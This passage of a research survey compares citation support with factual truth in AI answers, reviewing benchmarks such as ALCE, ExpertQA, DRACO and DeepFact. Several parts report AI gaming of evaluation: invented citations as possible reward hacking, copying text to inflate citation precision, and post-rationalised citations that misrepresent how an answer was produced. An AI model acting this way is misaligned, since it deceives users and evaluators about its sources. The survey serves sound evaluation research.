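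Some training rewards may depend on citations that nobody checks. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) compared open models before and after the training that turns them into assistants. Asking for citations raised the rate of invented ones by about 42 to 48 percentage points more in the trained versions than in the originals. Naboulsi also built a preference model using only surface features of citations, with no information about whether the sources existed. It preferred the trained models' output 86% of the time, mainly because that output had more citations. Asked whether such rewards cause models to invent citations, his answer is "possibly, but not proven", since he didn't vary the reward during training and the models may just have been following the instruction to cite. A support check that opens the sources would catch invented citations, so they are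 mainly a problem for scores that lack such a check.

### When correctness improves as well

Correctness sometimes improves along with support when a system is optimised for support. Huang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing Large Language Model Attribution through Self-Improving*, trained a 13-billion-parameter Llama model on its own best answers. They kept only answers in which ALCE's entailment model classified every statement as supported, and ranked those higher if they covered more of the expected points. The model then also learned from pairs of better and worse answers. The table shows three rounds of this training. StrategyQA questions take several steps of reasoning but have yes-or-no answers, so accuracy on them is the closest of the three correctness measures to truth.

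| Round | ASQA recall | ASQA answers found (%) | ELI5 recall | ELI5 claims found (%) | StrategyQA recall | StrategyQA accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 23.2 | 39.2 | 9.9 | 11.9 | 9.4 | 61.2 |
| 1 | 68.8 | 42.2 | 47.4 | 11.3 | 44.4 | 73.4 |
| 2 | 76.1 | 42.9 | 65.6 | 10.0 | 51.9 | 72.7 |
| 3 | 76.2 | 44.2 | 62.4 | 9.6 | 60.0 | 69.6 |

On ASQA, both scores rose throughout. On ELI5, recall became six times as high while coverage fell slightly each round, even though the training also rewarded coverage. On StrategyQA, the first round improved both recall and accuracy, and the next two raised recall by 16 points but lowered accuracy by 4. That drop is small enough that chance may explain part of it, but it fits the idea that early gains in recall come from using the sources better and later gains come increasingly from something else.

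The same entailment model supplied the training signal and the final recall scores, which may inflate the gains. People who checked a small sample found full support for 76.2% of the trained model's statements, compared with 68.5% of ChatGPT's, so the high recall wasn't only an artefact. They rated the two models about equally correct.

Li and Ng's system uses citation scores while answering and involves no training. It writes one sentence at a time, running a new search for each, and explores several possible continuations. It scores each partial answer on its citations and writing quality, then continues from the most promising one. With GPT-4o on ASQA, it reached a citation recall of 89.5 and found 50.1% of the expected answers. Without the citation score, those figures fell to 81.3 and 46.7%. Perhaps the score helped because the system could look for another page when a sentence lacked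 support.

*MCite-RL* (2026), which trains systems that answer from images as well as text, also reports better performance with a citation reward, both on questions like those in training and on unfamiliar ones.

It's hard to know how much the citation reward contributes to such gains. Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *DR Tulu*, trained an 8-billion-parameter deep research agent by rewarding it mainly for meeting criteria that a language model wrote for each question, with an extra reward for citations. Reinforcement learning raised its average accuracy on short factual questions from 58.0% to 61.3%, although this stage of training used only questions that call for long answers. But when the researchers continued one training run both with and without the citation reward, the results were comparable. They also warn that an agent could cheat by copying text to raise its citation precision.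 The criteria change during training, so the language model can add one that penalises copying when it appears in the agent's answers.

### Citations found after the fact

A model can also get credit for citations without using the cited sources to answer. It can produce a statement from memory and then find a document that fits it, which Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalisation.

- Document 1 names Berlin as the German capital.
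- Document 2 praises Berlin's night-life and doesn't mention that the city is the capital.

The model may take the answer "Berlin" from document 1 and cite that document. Or it may generate "Berlin" from its training and cite document 1 because the document supports the answer. The two responses are identical, and both pass a support check. The model may also generate the answer from its training and cite document 2 just because it contains the word "Berlin", but a competent judge would reject that citation.

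Wallat and colleagues therefore distinguish *correct* citations from *faithful* ones. A citation is correct if the cited document supports the statement, and faithful if the document also influenced what the model wrote. A post-rationalised citation to document 1 is correct but not faithful, so it misrepresents how the model produced the answer even though nothing in the answer is false.

The researchers tested for the problem in Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere had trained to write cited answers. They gave it questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real Google searches that Wikipedia can answer, along with five short Wikipedia passages for each question. After the model answered, they took a cited phrase from its answer, such as "Emperor penguin", and added it to the end of a different document. These phrases were usually two to four tokens (words or parts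 of words) long. The researchers then had the model answer the question again. The phrase reappeared in 63% to 70% of the new answers, and they counted how often the model cited the altered document for it.

| Document that received the phrase | Cited for the phrase (%) |
|---|---|
| Random document | 12 |
| Document the model had considered relevant but not cited | 57 |
| Document the model had cited for something else | 55 |

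Wallat and colleagues report in their summary that up to 57% of citations lacked faithfulness, but this is the highest rate in a test designed to provoke the fault, not the share of ordinary citations that are post-rationalised. The experiment is also more direct evidence that the model attaches citations by matching words than that it answers from memory, because the model could have taken the fact from the original document, which was still available, and then cited the altered one as well. They acknowledge that they tested one model on one dataset, and that they assumed the added text doesn't change how the model arrives at its answer.

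A post-rationalised citation often makes no difference to factual accuracy. If the cited page is right and supports the statement, the statement is true even if the model wrote it from memory and added the citation afterwards. Ignoring the retrieved documents can even help. For example, a model that remembers that people shouldn't eat rocks gives a better answer than one that repeats a joke from a retrieved page saying they should.

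A citation is weaker evidence for a claim when the system searches until it finds a page that supports it. Suppose a page on the subject has a 20% chance of containing the claim if it is true and a 5% chance if it is false. If the system checks only one page and finds the claim there, the claim's probability rises from 0.50 to 0.80 by Bayes' rule. If the system instead checks 20 independent pages and cites any that contain the claim, it will find support for 99% of true claims and 64% of false ones. The citation then raises the probability only to 0.61, although the cited page and the support verdict are the same in both cases.

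Citation recall can also mislead when the test questions are more familiar to the model than the questions people will ask. A model that answers from memory can have high recall and high accuracy on well-known facts. On recent events or obscure subjects, its memory will more often be wrong, and if it can still find an outdated or mistaken page that agrees, recall may stay high while accuracy falls. If the judge is lenient enough to accept the page about Berlin's night-life, it will also count claims as supported by the sources when they came only from the model's memory.

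## Studies that measured support and accuracy on the same answers

Few researchers have judged the same statements for both support and truth. In many studies that seem to compare the two, "accuracy" means agreement with a reference list, coverage of expected facts, or even support itself. When researchers have measured both, the results often differ widely, most commonly because statements are true but badly cited.

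### Answers written from memory

In an early study from 2023, Gao and colleagues tested two ways for ChatGPT to answer the questions in ELI5, the part of ALCE that needs longer explanations. In one, ChatGPT wrote from five retrieved passages and cited them as it went. In the other, it wrote from memory, and a program then cited the best match for each sentence from 100 retrieved passages.

| ChatGPT on ELI5 | Written from passages | Written from memory |
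|---|---|---|
| Citation recall | 51.1 | 15.5 |
| Claim recall | 12.0 | 18.6 |

To calculate claim recall, ALCE uses an older OpenAI model to write three short claims that a good answer should contain, and an entailment model to test whether the answer entails each one. An answer that entails one of the three scores 33.3, however many false sentences it also contains. An accurate answer that makes three different points scores zero, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their claims may not cover every good answer. Claim recall therefore measures coverage. The ELI5 results show that coverage can rise while support falls sharply, but they don't show how many sentences were false.

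The researchers read the answers and found that irrelevant passages had distracted the model when it wrote from sources. The answers it wrote from memory were often correct but unlike any retrieved passage, so the program could not find a good citation to support them.

QAMPARI, whose questions ask for lists, allows a closer comparison of support and accuracy. ALCE treats each list item as a statement and measures both the share of items supported by their citations and the share that appear in a reference list.

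| System on QAMPARI | Supported items (%) | Correct items (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, summaries of ten passages | 23.6 | 21.2 | +2.4 |
| GPT-4, 20 passages | 27.4 | 26.2 | +1.2 |
| ChatGPT, five passages | 20.5 | 20.8 | −0.3 |
| LLaMA-2-Chat 13B, five passages | 9.6 | 18.2 | −8.6 |
| ChatGPT, from memory | 10.0 | 19.8 | −9.8 |

The last column, *R* − *A*, is the share of items that were supported but incorrect minus the share that were correct but unsupported. When ChatGPT wrote from memory, at least 9.8% of items were therefore correct but unsupported, which is about half of its correct items. With five passages, the two scores are almost equal, but there could still be many items of both kinds if their shares are similar.

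"Correct" here means an exact match with the reference list. A right answer that the list omits or spells differently counts as wrong, so true accuracy was probably higher than the table shows.

### Coverage and support under other names

Some newer benchmarks have a "factual accuracy" score that also mainly measures coverage. *DRACO* (2026), a benchmark from the AI search company Perplexity, has 100 research tasks adapted from its users' requests. Domain experts wrote an average of 39.3 criteria per task, including 20.5 on factual accuracy and 4.8 on citations. A judging model decides whether a report meets each criterion, and the score is a weighted total.

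Of the 20.5 accuracy criteria, 20.1 reward a report for something it should contain and only 0.4 penalize something it shouldn't. A report that correctly states 15 of 20 equally weighted facts and adds 30 false ones would score 75% for accuracy, unless one of the false statements matches a penalty that an expert included.

*DRACO*'s citation criteria mostly reward a report for citing primary documents and don't test whether the cited page supports each sentence. The difference between a system's citation and accuracy scores therefore doesn't measure how often supported statements are false. Perplexity's own agent had the best overall score, 70.5%.

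*DRBench* (2025), which tests research agents on business tasks, reports a "factuality" score that measures support rather than accuracy. A finding fails if it has no citation or cites a source that doesn't exist. For the rest, a judge reads the five most relevant parts of the cited document and decides whether they support the finding.

Coverage is still worth measuring alongside citation recall. In *DREAM*, Ben Avraham, Li and colleagues (2026) have an AI agent research each question and write a checklist of facts that a complete report should contain. For a question about TikTok's legal status in the United States, one item was whether the report gave the current deadline for selling the app, 23 January 2026. Coverage is the share of checklist items that the report satisfies.

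The researchers tried this on 20 fast-changing topics. A research agent wrote three reports on each, using information up to December 2025, January 2025 and January 2024. Average coverage was 79%, 45% and 22%, respectively. They didn't check these reports' citations, but an outdated report can cite outdated pages accurately, so a support check might have found little wrong.

*DRBench Pro* (2026) arranges the expected facts in a tree and measures coverage by breadth and depth. Breadth is the number of lines of research a report covers, and depth is how far it follows each chain of related facts.

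### Experts judging answers in their own fields

In *ExpertQA*, Malaviya, Lee and colleagues (2023) came closer to measuring support and truth directly. They recruited 484 people with formal training and at least three years' experience in one of 32 fields, and had them write questions from their own work. Six systems then answered the questions, including Bing Chat, GPT-4 writing citations from memory, systems that read search results before writing, and systems that searched for citations afterwards.

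The experts read the answers to their own questions and judged, for each sentence, whether the citation supported it, whether they considered the source reliable and whether every word was factually correct. Accuracy in this study is therefore one expert's opinion, given on a five-point scale from "definitely correct" to "definitely incorrect". The collection covers 2,177 questions.

About 35% of medical sentences and 31% of legal ones lacked full support, and about 51% of medical sentences cited sources that the experts did not rate as fully reliable. The experts rated the sentences better on truth. They called just over half of all sentences definitely correct, and in many fields they rated more than 85% as correct. Other scores in the paper imply that at least about 84% of sentences across all fields were "probably" or "definitely" correct.

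Malaviya and colleagues report each set of ratings separately, so their percentages don't show how many sentences were supported but false. A rough estimate is possible for medicine, where 65% of sentences had full support. If medical sentences were as accurate as sentences overall, 84% were correct, so at least 19% were correct without full support. The released dataset includes the ratings for every sentence, so someone could count all four combinations of support and accuracy exactly.

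Experts also found the answers with some of the worst citations the most useful. They rated about 87% to 89% of the answers GPT-4 wrote from memory as useful, though more than 60% of its citations led to pages whose content didn't match. The share of answers rated useful was 73% to 80% for Bing Chat and for systems that read search results or other web pages first.

The experts rated truth hastily by the standards of later work. They spent about 14 minutes on a six-sentence answer, or a little over two minutes per sentence, and in that time they also rated the sources and corrected the text. In DeepFact, each claim took about 25 minutes. Malaviya and colleagues suspect the experts avoided "definitely correct" because they could not be sure so quickly.

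The study's experts also judged which sentences were fully supported by their citations. ALCE's entailment model accepted 78% of the fully supported sentences from a system that read Google results before writing, but only 24% of those from a system that searched Google afterwards. Automatic citation recall would therefore have exaggerated the difference between the two systems.

### News answers

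The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran a larger study with the BBC, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries rated 2,709 answers to 30 news questions. The answers came from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025.

The journalists gave each answer as a whole separate ratings for sourcing and accuracy. A sourcing problem could be a claim that its source didn't support, a missing source or a reference that nobody could check. Accuracy covered facts such as names, dates and events, and whether direct quotations matched the cited source, so the accuracy rating also partly measured support.

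Overall, 31% of answers had significant sourcing problems and 20% had significant accuracy problems. The rate of significant sourcing problems varied widely by assistant, from 72% of answers for Gemini to 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. The rate of significant accuracy problems was between 18% and 22% for all four. So at least half of Gemini's answers had a significant sourcing problem but no significant accuracy problem. Judging accuracy by sourcing would have made Gemini seem far less accurate than the others.

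The two ratings also changed independently over time. The BBC ran a similar test in December 2024, and its journalists' ratings can be compared across the two rounds. The share of Gemini's answers with significant accuracy problems fell from 46% to 25%, while the share with sourcing problems stayed at about 47%. ChatGPT and Perplexity improved on sourcing but not on accuracy. This is weaker evidence, because the second BBC round had only about 60 answers per assistant and the companies had changed some of the products between rounds.

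Copilot, for example, made a supported but false claim when the BBC asked it about bird flu. It said that a vaccine trial "is underway in Oxford" and cited a BBC article from 2006. A judge who ignored the article's date would have accepted the citation.

The journalists rated whole answers, so their percentages can't be converted into shares of true or supported statements. They had also told the assistants to use their own broadcaster's reporting where possible, which may have affected the sourcing.

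### How an independent truth check works

A truth check that is independent of the citations ignores what the answer cites and looks for evidence afresh. Ben Avraham and colleagues use these steps for research reports:

1. A model picks the 30 factual claims that matter most to the question. It uses today's date to interpret phrases such as "current status".
2. It writes neutral search queries for each claim. To check that inflation dropped to 2%, it searches for the current inflation rate, because a query containing "2%" would favour pages that agree.
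3. It goes through the pages it finds twice, once for passages that confirm the claim and once for passages that contradict it.
4. A judging model weighs both sets of passages and labels the claim supported, partially supported, contradicted or unverifiable.

The score gives half credit for partial support and leaves out unverifiable claims:

factuality = (supported + 0.5 × partially supported) / (supported + partially supported + contradicted)

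Suppose that 12 of the 30 claims are supported, 4 are partially supported, 4 are contradicted and 10 are unverifiable. Counting partial support as half and excluding the unverifiable claims, factuality is 14/20, or 0.70. It would be 0.80 if all 10 unverifiable claims were supported and 0.47 if all were contradicted. Pages that don't load create a similar uncertainty in citation recall.

To compare this method with a citation check, the researchers wrote 15 pairs of claims, each with a true claim that had a good source and a false claim that had a source that seemed to support it. One false claim, from a 2019 study, was that about 46% of bitcoin transactions involve illegal activity. The true version was that less than 1% of cryptocurrency transactions are illicit. Another false claim was that drivers must change their engine oil every 3,000 miles.

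The researchers then replaced a growing share of the true claims with false ones. Du and colleagues' citation accuracy score, FACT, stayed at about 100% even when every claim was false, while the independent factuality score fell almost in line with the share of true claims.

The researchers chose every claim to produce this result, so the study doesn't show how common supported but false statements are. Many of the false claims are familiar myths that are easy to refute with a search. A few are debatable, such as the claim that widespread use of electric cars "may increase emissions".

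The researchers also ran both kinds of check on reports that three open-source agents wrote in response to 231 questions.

| Agent | Citation integrity | Factuality | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain Open Deep Research | 15.9 | 44.6 | 66.0 |
| Smolagents Open Deep Research | 4.8 | 58.2 | 76.0 |
| Tongyi Deep Research | 1.0 | 55.1 | 58.0 |

Citation integrity is the harmonic mean of the share of claims that have a citation and the share of cited claims that their sources support, with half credit for partial support. The agent with the highest citation integrity had the lowest factuality. LangChain's agent cited sources for roughly 75% to 80% of its claims, but those citations had a support score of only about 10% to 20%. Smolagents' agent rarely cited anything, but its few citations had a higher support score.

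The agents ran on different language models, which may explain the order, and three agents are too few to show that citing more makes reports less accurate. Still, a reader could not have estimated the factuality score of 58 from the citation score of 5. The factuality score itself only approximates the share of true claims, since a report whose claims were all partially supported would score 50.

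### How DeepFact made its labels

Automatic checks of factual accuracy can be unreliable. Malaviya and colleagues tested an early one that split each sentence into small claims, retrieved three passages per claim from Google and had GPT-3.5 judge the claims. Its F1 score for detecting sentences that experts had not rated as correct was 0.12, where 1 is perfect.

To compare such checkers, researchers need labels that are more reliable than the checkers themselves. In DeepFact, where doctoral students working alone had judged only 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly, Huang and colleagues improved the labels by a method they call Audit-then-Score:

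1. A student labels each claim and gives reasons.
2. An AI checker labels the same claims. Where it disagrees with the student, it submits its own verdict and evidence.
3. The student compares the two arguments and changes the label only if the checker's evidence is stronger.
4. A more capable checker then challenges the revised labels.

Most of the gain came in the first of the three rounds. On 22.4% of the hidden claims, students corrected their own mistake after seeing a correct verdict. On another 13.3%, they rejected a wrong verdict, and on only 2.8%, a wrong verdict misled them. Later rounds needed less work because there were fewer disagreements. The number of test claims needing expert attention fell from 621 at the start to 182 in the last round.

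The researchers then used the final labels to test several checkers, including their own, DeepFact-Eval. In the table, a claim is "confirmed" if the wider literature supports it and "unconfirmed" if the literature contradicts it or leaves it open.

| Checker, running on GPT-4.1 | Accuracy (%) | Confirmed claims it accepts (%) | Accepted claims that are confirmed (%) | Cost per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
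| FIRE, the best earlier fact-checker | 58.5 | 58.3 | 69.2 | negligible |
| GPT-Researcher, a research agent used as a checker | 69.1 | 98.9 | 66.7 | $0.18 |
| DeepFact-Eval, ten claims at a time | 76.3 | 89.0 | 76.4 | $0.21 |
| DeepFact-Eval, one claim at a time | 83.4 | 88.2 | 85.7 | $1.16 |

About 60% of the test claims were confirmed, so accepting every claim would have scored about 60%, slightly better than FIRE. FIRE was built for simple facts that a quick search can verify or refute. The evidence for a claim in a research report is often spread through a whole paper, and checkers like FIRE tend to reject a claim when they can't find a passage that states it. GPT-Researcher, by contrast, accepted almost every confirmed claim, but the published rates imply that it also accepted about three-quarters of the unconfirmed ones, often because a source was on the same topic.

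DeepFact-Eval uses the whole report as context for the claim, searches widely and summarizes each document it finds. It then runs detailed follow-up queries on each document, since a summary may omit the detail needed to judge the claim. If the evidence is still insufficient, it searches again until its budget runs out. It accepted a little under a quarter of the unconfirmed claims. Replacing GPT-4.1 with GPT-5 raised its accuracy to 87.2%.

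The comparison may favour DeepFact-Eval, because it was the challenger in the second and third rounds of labelling and students revised some of the labels after reading its arguments. Huang and colleagues recognize that labels can drift towards a checker's habits and plan further expert reviews. DeepFact-Eval agreed with 84.6% and 82.0% of the labels in two older collections that it had no part in labelling, so the advantage is probably modest. The researchers raised these figures to 94.7% and 93.0% by re-examining only the disagreements, which could not have lowered them.

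Excluding the planted errors, 27% of the test claims were unconfirmed. The researchers deliberately chose important and risky claims, so the share of unconfirmed claims in whole reports is probably smaller. If 73% of a report's claims were confirmed, a checker with DeepFact-Eval's error rates would estimate about 70%, because the confirmed claims it rejected would nearly offset the unconfirmed claims it accepted. It would be much less reliable for deciding which sentences to delete, since nearly three in ten of the claims it rejected would be confirmed ones.

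### What a truth check cannot settle

Huang and colleagues describe their checkers as literature reviewers, which can't run an experiment when published studies conflict or don't address the question. If a correct result appears in only one new paper, there may be no other source to confirm it. DeepFact's test results combine contradicted and inconclusive claims, so an unconfirmed claim may be false or just unsettled.

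A fresh search can also confirm a falsehood, as it could have for the coati's invented nickname. Neutral queries and searches for contrary evidence help only if someone has published a correction and the search engine finds it. A checker that uses the same search engine as the answering system may miss the same pages.

Nor does checking claims one at a time reveal that an answer as a whole is misleading.

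### Measures to report beside citation recall

The most direct way to supplement citation recall is to judge each statement twice, once on whether its citation supports it and once on whether it is true. *CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark for comparing research reports, instructs its judge to do this. The judge may use only the originally cited passages for the first verdict but all the available evidence for the second. A citation that doesn't support its statement fails even if other sources do, and the judge can't count a page it was unable to obtain as contradicting the statement. An evaluator can then directly count the statements that are supported but false and those that are unsupported but true.

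A random sample is enough for an estimate. If 10 of 100 sampled statements are supported but false, the 95% margin of error is about six percentage points, not counting the checker's mistakes. Checking 100 statements at DeepFact-Eval's higher price would cost $116.

| Measure | Error it catches | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Separate support and truth verdicts on a sample | Supported but false statements, and true ones that recall marks down | $0.21 to $1.16 per claim with DeepFact-Eval, or about 25 minutes of expert time |
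| Coverage of a checklist | Missing or outdated facts, and answers that say very little | 45 to 60 minutes for an expert's first draft per task in *DRACO*, or an agent's search |
| Citation precision | Useless citations added to raise recall | One more verdict per citation |
| Source suitability | Sources that are not credible on the subject | One label per page |
| Balance on disputed questions | Answers that give only one side | One label per statement |
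| Share of cited pages the judge could not read | Scores that depend on failed downloads | Almost nothing |
| Human review of the judge's verdicts | A judge that is too lenient or too strict | A few hundred human verdicts |
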